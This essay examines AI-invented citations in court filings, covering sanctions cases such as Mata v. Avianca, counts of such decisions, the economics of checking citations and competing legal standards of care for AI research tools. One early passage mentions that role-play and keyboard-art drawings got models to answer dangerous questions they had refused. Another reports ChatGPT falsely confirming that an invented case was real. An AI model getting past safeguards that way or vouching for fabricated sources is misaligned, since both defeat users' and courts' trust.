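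### A difference in kind or in degree

Schneier and Sanders list several ways in which models err like people. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers to a poll. Models tend to give familiar names, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Models also retrieve information from the start and end of a long document better than from the middle. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people.

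People also bluff, and those with Korsakoff's syndrome may describe events that never happened and believe what they say. Like models, people are more likely to misremember a fact they have met only once. Spiro found that the models had inherited some human biases. Across five subject areas, the average errors of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. But five areas are very few, and the correlation after the release was −0.28, so this is weak evidence at most.

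Other failures have no obvious human counterpart. Schneier and Sanders mention models that refused a dangerous question in plain words but answered it when the words were drawn as pictures made of keyboard symbols, a trick that would fool no person.

The evidence suggests that most of the errors discussed here differ from human errors in degree rather than in kind. Invented references are the best case for a difference in kind. A person who writes out the author names, volume and page numbers of a nonexistent article has either copied them from somewhere or made them up, and someone who makes them up normally knows it. An invented reference is therefore good evidence of copying or dishonesty when a person wrote it, but not when a model did. Someone who pastes a model's invented reference into a document may believe it is real. In that case, anyone who judges him as if he had composed it himself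 will mistake a failure to check for fraud.

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number, and asks whether a person could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. Invented references do fairly well on this test despite their strangeness, because a search usually exposes them. A miscitation that a model repeats to all its users does much worse, because it looks like an ordinary human error and a colleague who asks the same model for a second opinion may get the same mistake.

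## Invented cases in court filings and the fault of the person who files

A judge who cannot find a case cited in a filing can order the lawyer to produce it and to explain under oath where it came from. Court decisions are therefore the best record of what people did with a model's invented references and what others blamed them for. The most influential decision is *Mata v. Avianca*, issued in New York in June 2023. The version of ChatGPT that the lawyers used is long obsolete, but other courts had cited the decision more than 260 times by June 2026.

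### From prompt to penalty

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year limit set by an international treaty, the Montreal Convention. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority for their argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

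Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". Judge Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca* quotes his prompts. He first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it discussed the law in general terms without citing a case. His later prompts included "provide case law" and "show me more cases", which presupposed that such cases existed. ChatGPT's replies included an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly decided by a federal appeals court in 2019.

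Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing. Schwartz had at some point looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

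In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got an extension by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A lawyer who read the supposed decision would have had good reason to distrust it, even though the citation looked normal.

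Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered yes. The lawyers first admitted the truth on 25 May. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly and severally, so the court could collect the full amount from any of them. They also had to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

Castel penalized the lawyers for more than failing to check the cases. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases. He found bad faith in their false statements and in "acts of conscious avoidance", which means suspecting the truth and choosing not to confirm it.

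Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his order as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the research services Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the invented opinion along with the order and added links to the other invented cases it cited. They replaced the text with an image within days.

### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, began listing such decisions in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. His worldwide total was 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

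Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The list covers false quotations and misstated holdings as well as invented cases. It counts decisions regardless of the punishment, so a judge's warning can count as much as a suspension.

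An error reaches the database only if somebody notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the software company Clio compared an earlier count of 955 American decisions with about 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000. This is the rate at which errors are detected, so it leaves out any invented case that both the opponent and the judge miss.

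The quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models. This is plausible, but delay in finding decisions may explain part of it. If the quarterly totals cover the whole database, 944 of its decisions date from before 2026, 232 more than it contained at the end of December 2025. Recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Errors may also have become harder to spot, as the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggested in February 2026. Chief Judge Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) describes a shift from invented cases to false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases.

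Most of the people in the American part of the database have no lawyer. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, including 885 involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The tool was usually unknown. When an entry named one, it was most often ChatGPT, but between 30 and 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers.

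Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms in 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms were solo practices, and another 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. The study did not compare the cases with how much litigation such firms handle, so it does not show that small firms are more careless. Large firms also have more people who can catch a false citation before it reaches a court.

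In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had found 100 suspected or confirmed cases by October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). There too, people without lawyers made most of the errors reported in 2026, often in employment tribunals.

### Careless, dishonest or both

Rule 11 applies to anyone who presents a filing to an American federal court, with or without a lawyer. That person certifies that, to the best of their belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the filing's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. An argument can be weak, or even wrong, without breaking the rule, but Judge Castel reasoned that an invented opinion is neither existing law nor a basis for changing it.

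The words "under the circumstances" allow leniency towards people without legal training. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases in New York's state courts over a year. Six involved people without lawyers, who escaped large fines. But in a federal case in Mississippi, a man representing himself had to pay what it cost Amazon to respond to his invented citations.

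Carelessness is normally enough to break Rule 11, but some courts require bad faith when the judge raises the matter. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion and give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing, but a judge who acts on her own initiative does not have to offer that chance. For this reason, the federal appeals court that covers New York held in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003) that sanctions begun by a judge require subjective bad faith. Avianca had not asked for sanctions, so Castel needed to find out what Schwartz and LoDuca knew.

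Judges can avoid this difficulty by using other powers. A federal appeals court can discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit used this power to discipline Heather Hersh, who had not checked her brief. The court had listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Two of the fabricated quotations were attributed to *Cooter & Gell*, the Supreme Court decision that courts cite for the duty to investigate before filing.

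Lawyers also have professional duties, which state bars enforce. The duty of competence includes understanding the tools they use. The duty of candour means not deceiving the court, and New York's rule forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law or leave one uncorrected. A lawyer who carelessly but honestly files an invented case may therefore comply with this rule until he learns the truth and keeps quiet.

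The High Court in London distinguished between these kinds of fault in June 2025, when it considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited fictitious cases on behalf of a man seeking housing. In the other, a client had used AI for legal research and his solicitor had relied on that research. Dame Victoria Sharp's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) holds that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before advising a client or addressing a court. They have the same duty when someone else did the research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

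The consequences then depend on what the lawyer knew:

| Consequence in England | Fault required |
|---|---|
| Order to pay costs wasted by the error | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct |
| Referral to the professional regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer cites a false case |
| Contempt of court (up to two years in prison) | Knowing that the material is false, or not honestly believing it true |
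| Perverting the course of justice (up to life) | Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice |

Sharp added that public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer. The court also warned that judges at future hearings would ask whether the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms had taken practical steps to prevent such errors.

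### Why blaming the software fails

Under these rules, it mostly doesn't matter who or what wrote a false citation, because the lawyer's breach is presenting it unchecked. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough, but denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never established where the citations came from. The court still removed the citations and the related arguments, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

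Ignorance of how chatbots work was a more plausible excuse in early 2023, when Schwartz had only heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit wrote that if ignorance had ever been an excuse, it was "certainly no longer so". The court had considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the proposal because the existing rules already required accurate filings.

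Someone who cites an invented case may not have set out to use a language model. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 that a senior English prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". Looking up the case would have prevented the error, but a policy against using chatbots for research might not have.

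A specialist tool does not excuse the lawyer either. Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years of practice and no disciplinary record, represented a defendant at public expense in a drug case. He had a staff member load court documents into CoCounsel, an AI product from the owner of Westlaw, and then spent six hours working on its draft. The judges grew suspicious when they saw his brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

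Howe's briefs cited only real cases but included three quotations that did not exist. He also miscited two decisions. One had upheld a longer sentence for a defendant's leadership role, though he cited it as reversing that increase, and the other was decided on a point irrelevant to the appeal. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". Whatever tool they use, lawyers must verify that the cases they cite exist and support the propositions they are cited for. The judges pointed out that studies had already found frequent errors in research tools of this kind.

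The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent the opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. The error also delayed his client's criminal appeal, because the client needed a new lawyer and new briefs. The court gave Howe credit for promptly admitting everything, but it did not excuse him because he had a good record and the program was unfamiliar to him.

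### How courts divide the fault

Several people usually handle a filing before it reaches a judge, and each may assume that another has checked it. In April 2026 the large New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case contained hallucinations. The firm had two compulsory AI training courses and told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". In a letter to the judge, quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), the firm conceded that the lawyers had not followed its AI policy. A separate citation review then missed the errors.

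Sullivan & Cromwell listed roughly 40 corrections across several documents. Some of the mistakes were at least partly human, so the firm's review had also missed ordinary errors. Opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, had raised the problem (Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*). A written policy helps a firm show that it took its responsibilities seriously, but it is poor evidence that anybody checked the cited cases. Under Rule 11, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, so a court can hold it responsible without finding fault with its policy.

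In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. Each had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs with AI, and a local lawyer who signed them without reviewing them or knowing about the AI. On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* gives the penalties:

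| Lawyer | Fine | Barred from the district's courts |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state, for the plaintiff | $3,500 | Two years |
| Out-of-state, for the city | $2,500 | Two years |
| Local, for the plaintiff | $1,000 | No |
| Local, for the city | $1,000 | No |

Aycock sensibly treated the lawyers who had used AI as more at fault, while also warning local counsel against acting as a "rubberstamp". A local lawyer who signs a brief is offering the court a second check, which is useless if that lawyer simply trusts the first one's work. LoDuca had trusted Schwartz in much the same way.

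Opposing lawyers can also catch invented cases, and some courts now expect them to check. In September 2025 a California appeals court declined to make a lawyer who had cited fabricated material pay his opponents' fees, because the opponents had not alerted the court. A Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had failed to check nonexistent cases cited against his client, the ABA Journal reports. Failing to check is less serious than citing an invented case, because the opponent made no false statement. But clients pay their lawyers to answer the other side's authorities, which is hard to do without reading them.

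A lawyer's conduct after an error is found can matter as much as the error itself. Hersh first attributed her quotations to "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI until the court asked. The judges searched the sources she named, found none of the quotations there, and fined her $2,500. They wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been forthcoming. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that the sanctions might have been lighter if they had promptly disclosed their use of AI and apologised.

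This gives a lawyer a reason to confess, but it also makes the penalties a poor measure of how seriously courts treat unchecked citations. Much of the punishment in *Mata* and *Fletcher* was for misleading the judge afterwards. Larger sums often include compensation. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found the false citations, and the total in an Oregon case was about $110,000. In Vaquill's count, the median payment in American cases involving lawyers was $3,000, among the 158 entries that recorded one.

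### When the judge's order is wrong

Two American federal judges issued faulty rulings of their own in the summer of 2025. Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law at issue. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion after a lawyer pointed out false quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, the judges wrote that Wingate's law clerk had used the AI search service Perplexity and Neals's intern had used ChatGPT. Both drafts had gone out without the usual review.

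Like LoDuca, each judge signed somebody else's draft without checking it properly. But Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, not judges. The ordinary remedy for a bad ruling is to correct it or appeal, and other judges deal with a judge's misconduct. A litigant has less protection from a judge's mistake than a client has from a lawyer's, because the client can at least sue for malpractice.

False citations can also pass from a lawyer's draft into a judge's order. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted it. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order. The state's Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 for further false citations in the appeal. A wrong order binds people until someone overturns it, so the harm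 here went beyond wasted time.

### What checking is worth

Negligence law has a well-known way of deciding whether a precaution was worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Care is due if

B < P × L

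Suppose a brief contains 20 citations, checking all of them costs $300, and a brief with one or more invented cases causes a loss of $5,000. These figures are made up for illustration. If each citation has a 2 percent chance of being invented, independently of the others, the chance of at least one invention is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

and the expected loss is about $1,660, more than five times the cost of checking. Lower rates give different answers:

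| Citations invented | Chance of at least one in the brief | Expected loss | Worth $300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | $1,662 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | $477 | Yes |
| 0.31% | 6% | about $300 | Break-even |
| 0.1% | 2% | $99 | No |

On these figures, a lawyer whose tool invents one citation in a thousand would not be negligent if he filed the brief unchecked. But the calculation combines two precautions, searching for each case by name and reading it. Searching takes seconds per case. At $1 per citation, it costs $20 for the whole brief and is still worthwhile when 0.1 percent of citations are invented. Reading the cases costs the other $280 and mainly serves to catch miscitations. If 1 percent of the citations misstate a case, with the same loss, the brief has an 18 percent chance of containing such an error and the expected loss is $910. As tools improve, searching may therefore remain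 worthwhile long after users have stopped seeing invented cases, and reading could remain worthwhile even longer.

The loss must also include harm to everyone else. Castel listed the opponent's wasted time and money, the court's wasted time, the client's lost arguments and damage to the reputations of judges falsely named. A lawyer thinking only of himself would ignore most of these harms and would also consider his chance of not being caught. Suppose that 0.5 percent of citations are invented and opponents or judges catch half of the affected briefs. A lawyer who pays the full $5,000 loss only when caught would expect to pay about $240, which is less than the $300 cost of checking. But the expected loss to everyone is $477, so the negligence test would require him to check. This is an argument for penalties larger than the loss in the individual case, which fits Rule 11's aim of deterrence.

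The Sixth Circuit expects lawyers to examine "the accuracy of every citation", and Sharp's judgment sets no error rate below which this professional duty ends. The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance lets the degree of verification depend on the tool and the task. But a lawyer may not cite a case that nobody has looked up, even if the tool is right 999 times in 1,000.

This apparent strictness makes good economic sense. If every lawyer stopped checking once the error rate fell to 0.1 percent, about one brief in 50 would contain an invented case, and a judge would not know which. She would have to check every brief herself, doing the work the lawyers had skipped, or accept that some rulings would rest on fictitious law. Sharp makes a related point, quoting another judge's view that courts must be able to rely "without question" on the integrity of those who appear before them. If the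 duty to check lapsed as tools improved, courts would lose their reason for that reliance.

### Is it fair to expect people to notice?

People are bad at finding rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Someone who has read a thousand accurate citations from a model may likewise be less alert when reading the next one.

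People also tend to follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, which researchers call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by giving 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 45 percent.

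*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), by the American law professor Andrew Selbst, explains why negligence law is hard to apply to people who use AI to support their decisions. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, but these users often cannot foresee which output will be wrong. They also have limited attention and may have no way to assess the output, especially if the tool is supposed to detect things that people miss. If the law ignores these limits, users are blamed for errors they could not have caught, but if it accepts them as an excuse, victims may go without compensation.

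The argument is strong for a radiologist, who cannot look up the correct diagnosis in an index, but much weaker for an invented case. A lawyer can normally find out that *Varghese* is invented by searching a reliable database, however convincing the citation looks. The experiments tested people's judgment of images, and looking up a citation requires very little judgment. The experiments are better evidence against checking by eye, which is roughly what LoDuca did when he read for "flow".

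They also suggest where the fault lies in a firm that knows its staff use AI. Telling people to be vigilant is a weak precaution because vigilance tends to miss these errors. A stronger precaution is to require the search before every filing, whether or not anything looks suspicious, and to have software or a second person do it. Florida's Supreme Court moved in this direction in May 2026, when it amended the state's rules to require filings to include verification that their authorities exist and are accurately cited.

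*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American charity, that anyone can use to compare citations with court records. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for skipping the search, and a person without a lawyer can be expected to find out whether a case exists, at least after the court has warned them to check.

Miscitations are harder to catch for someone who used a chatbot because he could not afford a lawyer. He may find the case and read all of it without understanding that the court decided a narrower point, as in one of the decisions that Howe miscited. It is still fair to expect a lawyer to catch this, even though reading takes time, because lawyers are trained to do it and charge for it. The same standard would require a person without a lawyer to have the legal skill he used the chatbot to make up for.

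## What standard of care an AI system's error is measured against

A court can compare a lawyer who filed an invented case with a careful lawyer, who would have looked it up. The right comparison for an AI system is much less clear. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, but a system may avoid most human mistakes and still make one that no careful person would make. Legal scholars have proposed several standards, which can lead to opposite conclusions on the same facts.

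Consider an example in which all the figures are made up. A firm sells a research assistant, an AI system that supplies references. It invents one reference in 500 and gets the rest right. A careful human researcher invents none but corrupts one in 20, for instance by giving the wrong year. For every 1,000 references, the errors are:

| | Invented | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 2 | 0 |
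| Careful person | 0 | 50 |

A customer relies on one of the invented references, loses money and sues the firm. (Assume that the law compensates this kind of loss, which it often does not.)

### The system as a reasonable person

Ryan Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, argues that courts should judge some machines much as they judge people. A crane operator who mistakes the drop-off point and lands a steel frame on a passer-by is liable if he was careless. If a computer running the crane makes the same mistake, the supplier is probably strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was not careless. Replacing the operator with a computer therefore increases the legal risk even when the computer is safer.

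Abbott would apply negligence to a computer that does a job a person could do, provided the supplier proves that it is safer than a person on average. The court would then consider whether the computer's act was careless, regardless of how well its makers had designed it. The supplier would pay any damages because a computer owns nothing.

A system's overall safety record determines only whether the negligence standard applies. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that has fewer collisions than human drivers but hits more white cars. Its maker could still rely on the negligence standard after a collision with a white car. But if diagnostic software missed a lung cancer that a doctor should have found, the error would probably count as negligent, even if the software outperformed doctors overall.

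The assistant in the example might well pass the safety requirement, since it makes two errors per 1,000 references and a careful person makes 50. The court would then find the firm negligent because of the invented reference, which no careful person would have produced. The firm would have had a better defence if the assistant had given a wrong year instead, since careful people sometimes make that mistake.

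Rane also favours the reasonable person standard, both as a legal test and as a goal for AI developers. The reasonable person is more careful than the average person, who occasionally texts while driving. Courts don't normally lower the standard for someone who can't meet it. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. When his neighbour warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the fire spread to the neighbour's property. The man argued that he was not intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court held him liable. Rane argues that, by the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse harm by pointing out that AI models are known to behave erratically.

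The analogy suits the developer, who can listen to warnings, better than it suits the system. A careful person avoids inventing references without special effort, because he cites only works he has come across, so his example gives a developer no technique to copy. If the standard is that the system must not make errors a careful person would avoid, the developer is liable for every invented reference, whatever precautions it took. The *Walters* court rejected a similar standard because it amounted to strict liability. Abbott accepts that negligence already comes close to strict liability for people of below-average ability, whose best efforts may not meet the standard.

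For other errors, the human standard is too low. Software can copy a bibliographic record exactly, so an assistant that corrupted one reference in 20 would be a poor product, even though the careful person in the example does no better.

### When machines set the standard

Abbott expects computers to become safer than people eventually, and he would then judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. If a self-driving car would have stopped in about 100 feet, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott makes exceptions where a suitable computer did not exist, was unavailable or cost too much, or where there was another strong reason to use a person.

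He would also compare computers with one another. After a self-driving Audi hit a child, a court could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop. It could base the standard on the industry's customary, average or safest technology. In the research example, the firm looks careless if rival assistants invent one reference in 1,000 on average, because its product does so twice as often, but the same product looks good if the rivals average one in 250.

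However, a whole industry can be careless. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), two eye specialists had not tested a 32-year-old patient for glaucoma. Their profession did not routinely test people under 40 because the disease is very rare at that age. The Washington Supreme Court still found them negligent because the test was cheap and harmless. If every research assistant on the market lacked a cheap check for invented references, comparing them with one another would not reveal the fault.

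The comparison is also hard to make with language models. Abbott thinks it is easier to establish what a computer would have done than what a hypothetical person would have, which is surely true of stopping distances. But a language model may invent a reference on one attempt and not on the next, so a court learns little from testing a rival model once. It would need error rates from the same task, and these vary greatly with the subject and the number of references the user requests.

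### People and algorithms together

Mihailis Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, considers a purely human standard too low, because AI should outperform people at many tasks. But he also points out that many fields have too few algorithms for a comparison among them. His solution is to pool the two groups. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury more often than all the people and algorithms doing the same thing, taken together. As a formula, it is negligent if

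r > (1 − s) × h + s × a

Here r is the algorithm's own injury rate, h is the rate for people, a is the average rate for algorithms, and s is the share of the work that algorithms do.

Suppose that people and AI systems each supply half of all references, and that each error counts as an injury. People invent no references but get 50 per 1,000 wrong in other ways, while AI systems on average invent one per 1,000 and make no other errors. If only inventions count, the pooled rate is 0.5 per 1,000, and the research assistant is negligent because its rate is 2 per 1,000. If every faulty reference counts, the pooled rate is 25.5 per 1,000, and the assistant's rate is far below that.

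This standard is attractive because it encourages firms to release algorithms that reduce the total number of injuries. A firm can avoid liability by releasing an algorithm that is safer than the existing mix of people and machines. The standard also rises as algorithms improve and spread, so a product that was good enough one year may be negligent a few years later.

The standard may rise very slowly, though. If every faulty reference counts, the assistant's error rate stays below the pooled rate until AI systems supply about 98 percent of all references. If the assistant is the only AI system in its field, a equals r and the condition reduces to r > h, the comparison with humans that Diamantis considers too low a standard. His pool also includes careless people, whereas the reasonable person is always careful, so each drunk driver would make the standard slightly easier for a self-driving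 car to meet.

### The overall record

Abbott's safety requirement and Diamantis's test both use a system's overall record. A court that looked only at the error in the case before it would ignore the mistakes the system had prevented, and might discourage people from using a system that makes them safer.

But comparing overall records requires weighing different errors by the harm they do. The assistant makes 2 errors where the careful person makes 50, so the assistant does less harm in total only if an invented reference does less than 25 times as much harm as a corrupted one. A wrong year may waste a minute of a reader's time, while an invented study can leave a whole argument without support, so the careful person may well be safer. Abbott's example of the white cars has the same limit, because he assumes that collisions with white cars do no more harm than other collisions.

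A good record can also hide an error that would have been easy to prevent. The customer can fairly object that 998 correct references don't excuse the firm for skipping a simple check that would have caught the other two.

### The cost of a safer design

That objection is close to a test used in product liability. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Gerhard Wagner (2022) argues that surveying the public would not help courts decide whether a product is defective, because most people expect "safety" and have never considered how much of it they would pay for. Since no product is perfectly safe, a court has to compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. If no reasonable precaution would remove the risk, the court weighs the product's benefits against its total costs, including the harm.

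Wagner says that calling a product defective is another way of saying that the manufacturer breached its duty of care. Comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent is essentially Learned Hand's test for negligence, applied to a design. Suppose that looking up each reference in an index costs one cent and catches every invented one, and that an invented reference causes an average loss of $100. If one reference in 500 is invented, the expected loss is 20 cents per reference, so the firm should have added the lookup. The lookup would cost more than it saved only if fewer than one reference in 10,000 were invented. A court applying this test doesn't need to compare the assistant with a person or a rival system.

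American courts often combine this approach with a test of what ordinary consumers expect, as Rane explains. Under that test, a defect becomes harder to show as the public hears more about invented references, because people are less likely to expect a chatbot to avoid them. A firm that calls its product a research assistant would have trouble using public awareness as a defense, because the name encourages customers to expect real sources.

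In the *Hastings Law Journal*, Peck predicts that courts will come to prefer the consumer expectations test, because claimants can't reasonably be expected to examine and improve millions of lines of code. This objection is weak for invented references, because the claimant can point to a search that runs after the model has answered, without seeing the model's code. It is stronger for miscitations, which are much harder to catch automatically.

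### Why the yardsticks disagree

In the example, the yardsticks give these results:

| Yardstick | Comparison (errors per 1,000 references, unless stated) | Fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable person, single error | A careful person would not have made it | Yes |
| Other AI systems | 2 against 1 | Yes |
| People and AI pooled, inventions only | 2 against 0.5 | Yes |
| People and AI pooled, all faulty references | 2 against 25.5 | No |
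| Overall record against a careful person, by number of errors | 2 against 50 | No |
| Overall record against a careful person, by harm | Depends on whether an invention does over 25 times the harm | Unclear |
| Cost of a safer design | 1 cent against 20 cents per reference | Yes |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the same kind of mistake. Diamantis's test can give opposite answers depending on whether the court compares invented references only with other invented references or with faulty references in general. The idea of reasonable care doesn't settle that choice, though the choice would hardly matter if machines made the same mistakes as people. In America a jury ordinarily decides what was reasonable, according to Lawfare, so two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same record without either misunderstanding it.

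The cost of a safer design is the most useful standard for judging invented references, because an inexpensive precaution exists and its effect is easy to measure. The standard is less useful for errors that nobody knows how to prevent at a reasonable cost.

### Predictable in general but not in particular

The firm might also argue that it could not have foreseen the error, and in one sense this is true. Its engineers knew the assistant would sometimes invent references, but they could not have predicted this title, these authors, or which customer would receive them.

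Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Rane illustrates this with *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949). A company had a man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable even though nobody could have foreseen the rat's role, because an explosion is a foreseeable result of using gasoline near a flame.

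This rule makes sense because most precautions work against a whole class of accidents. Keeping gasoline away from the heater prevents an explosion whether a spark or a rat would have set it off. In the same way, searching an index catches an invented paper no matter whose name is on it. If claimants had to show that the developer could have predicted the exact falsehood, they would almost never succeed, and the developers with the most erratic systems would have the best defence. (Actual malice in American defamation law is different, because it concerns what the defendant knew about the particular statement.)

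Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a court describes it. The description "AI systems make mistakes" would make almost any accident foreseeable, but a developer couldn't tell from it what to do. If the court instead used a description as narrow as "The assistant will credit this doctor with a paper on asthma", it would excuse every error. Invented references are a sensible category because researchers have measured them and a specific precaution exists.

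The loss must also be foreseeable. A firm that sells its assistant to hospitals can foresee that a doctor might rely on an invented drug trial. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is further from the patient, and a court might find the injury too remote from the developer's conduct.

A firm is not negligent merely because it could foresee harm. Car makers know that their cars will kill people, but selling cars is not in itself negligent. Rane concludes that firms should deploy erratic systems only with reasonable precautions, if at all, but a court still needs a standard for deciding which precautions are reasonable.

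### Whose error is it?

It may be a mistake to look for a standard of care for the machine itself. Daria Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, objects to the idea that AI causes harm by itself. She prefers to call the harm "AI-mediated", because a system's output depends on how people chose the data, trained and tested the model, and put it to use. In her view, humans still have control, but it is spread among many people. Describing the system as autonomous and unpredictable can lead courts and lawmakers to overlook precautions that those people could have taken.

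In the research example, people at the firm decided how to score the model's answers, whether to add a search, how many references to test before release and what to promise customers. Kim would have the court examine those decisions. She would hold professional developers and operators to a higher standard than ordinary users. Current technical knowledge and good practice in the field would inform that standard. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi considers whether the people who build AI models should owe a professional standard of care, as doctors do.

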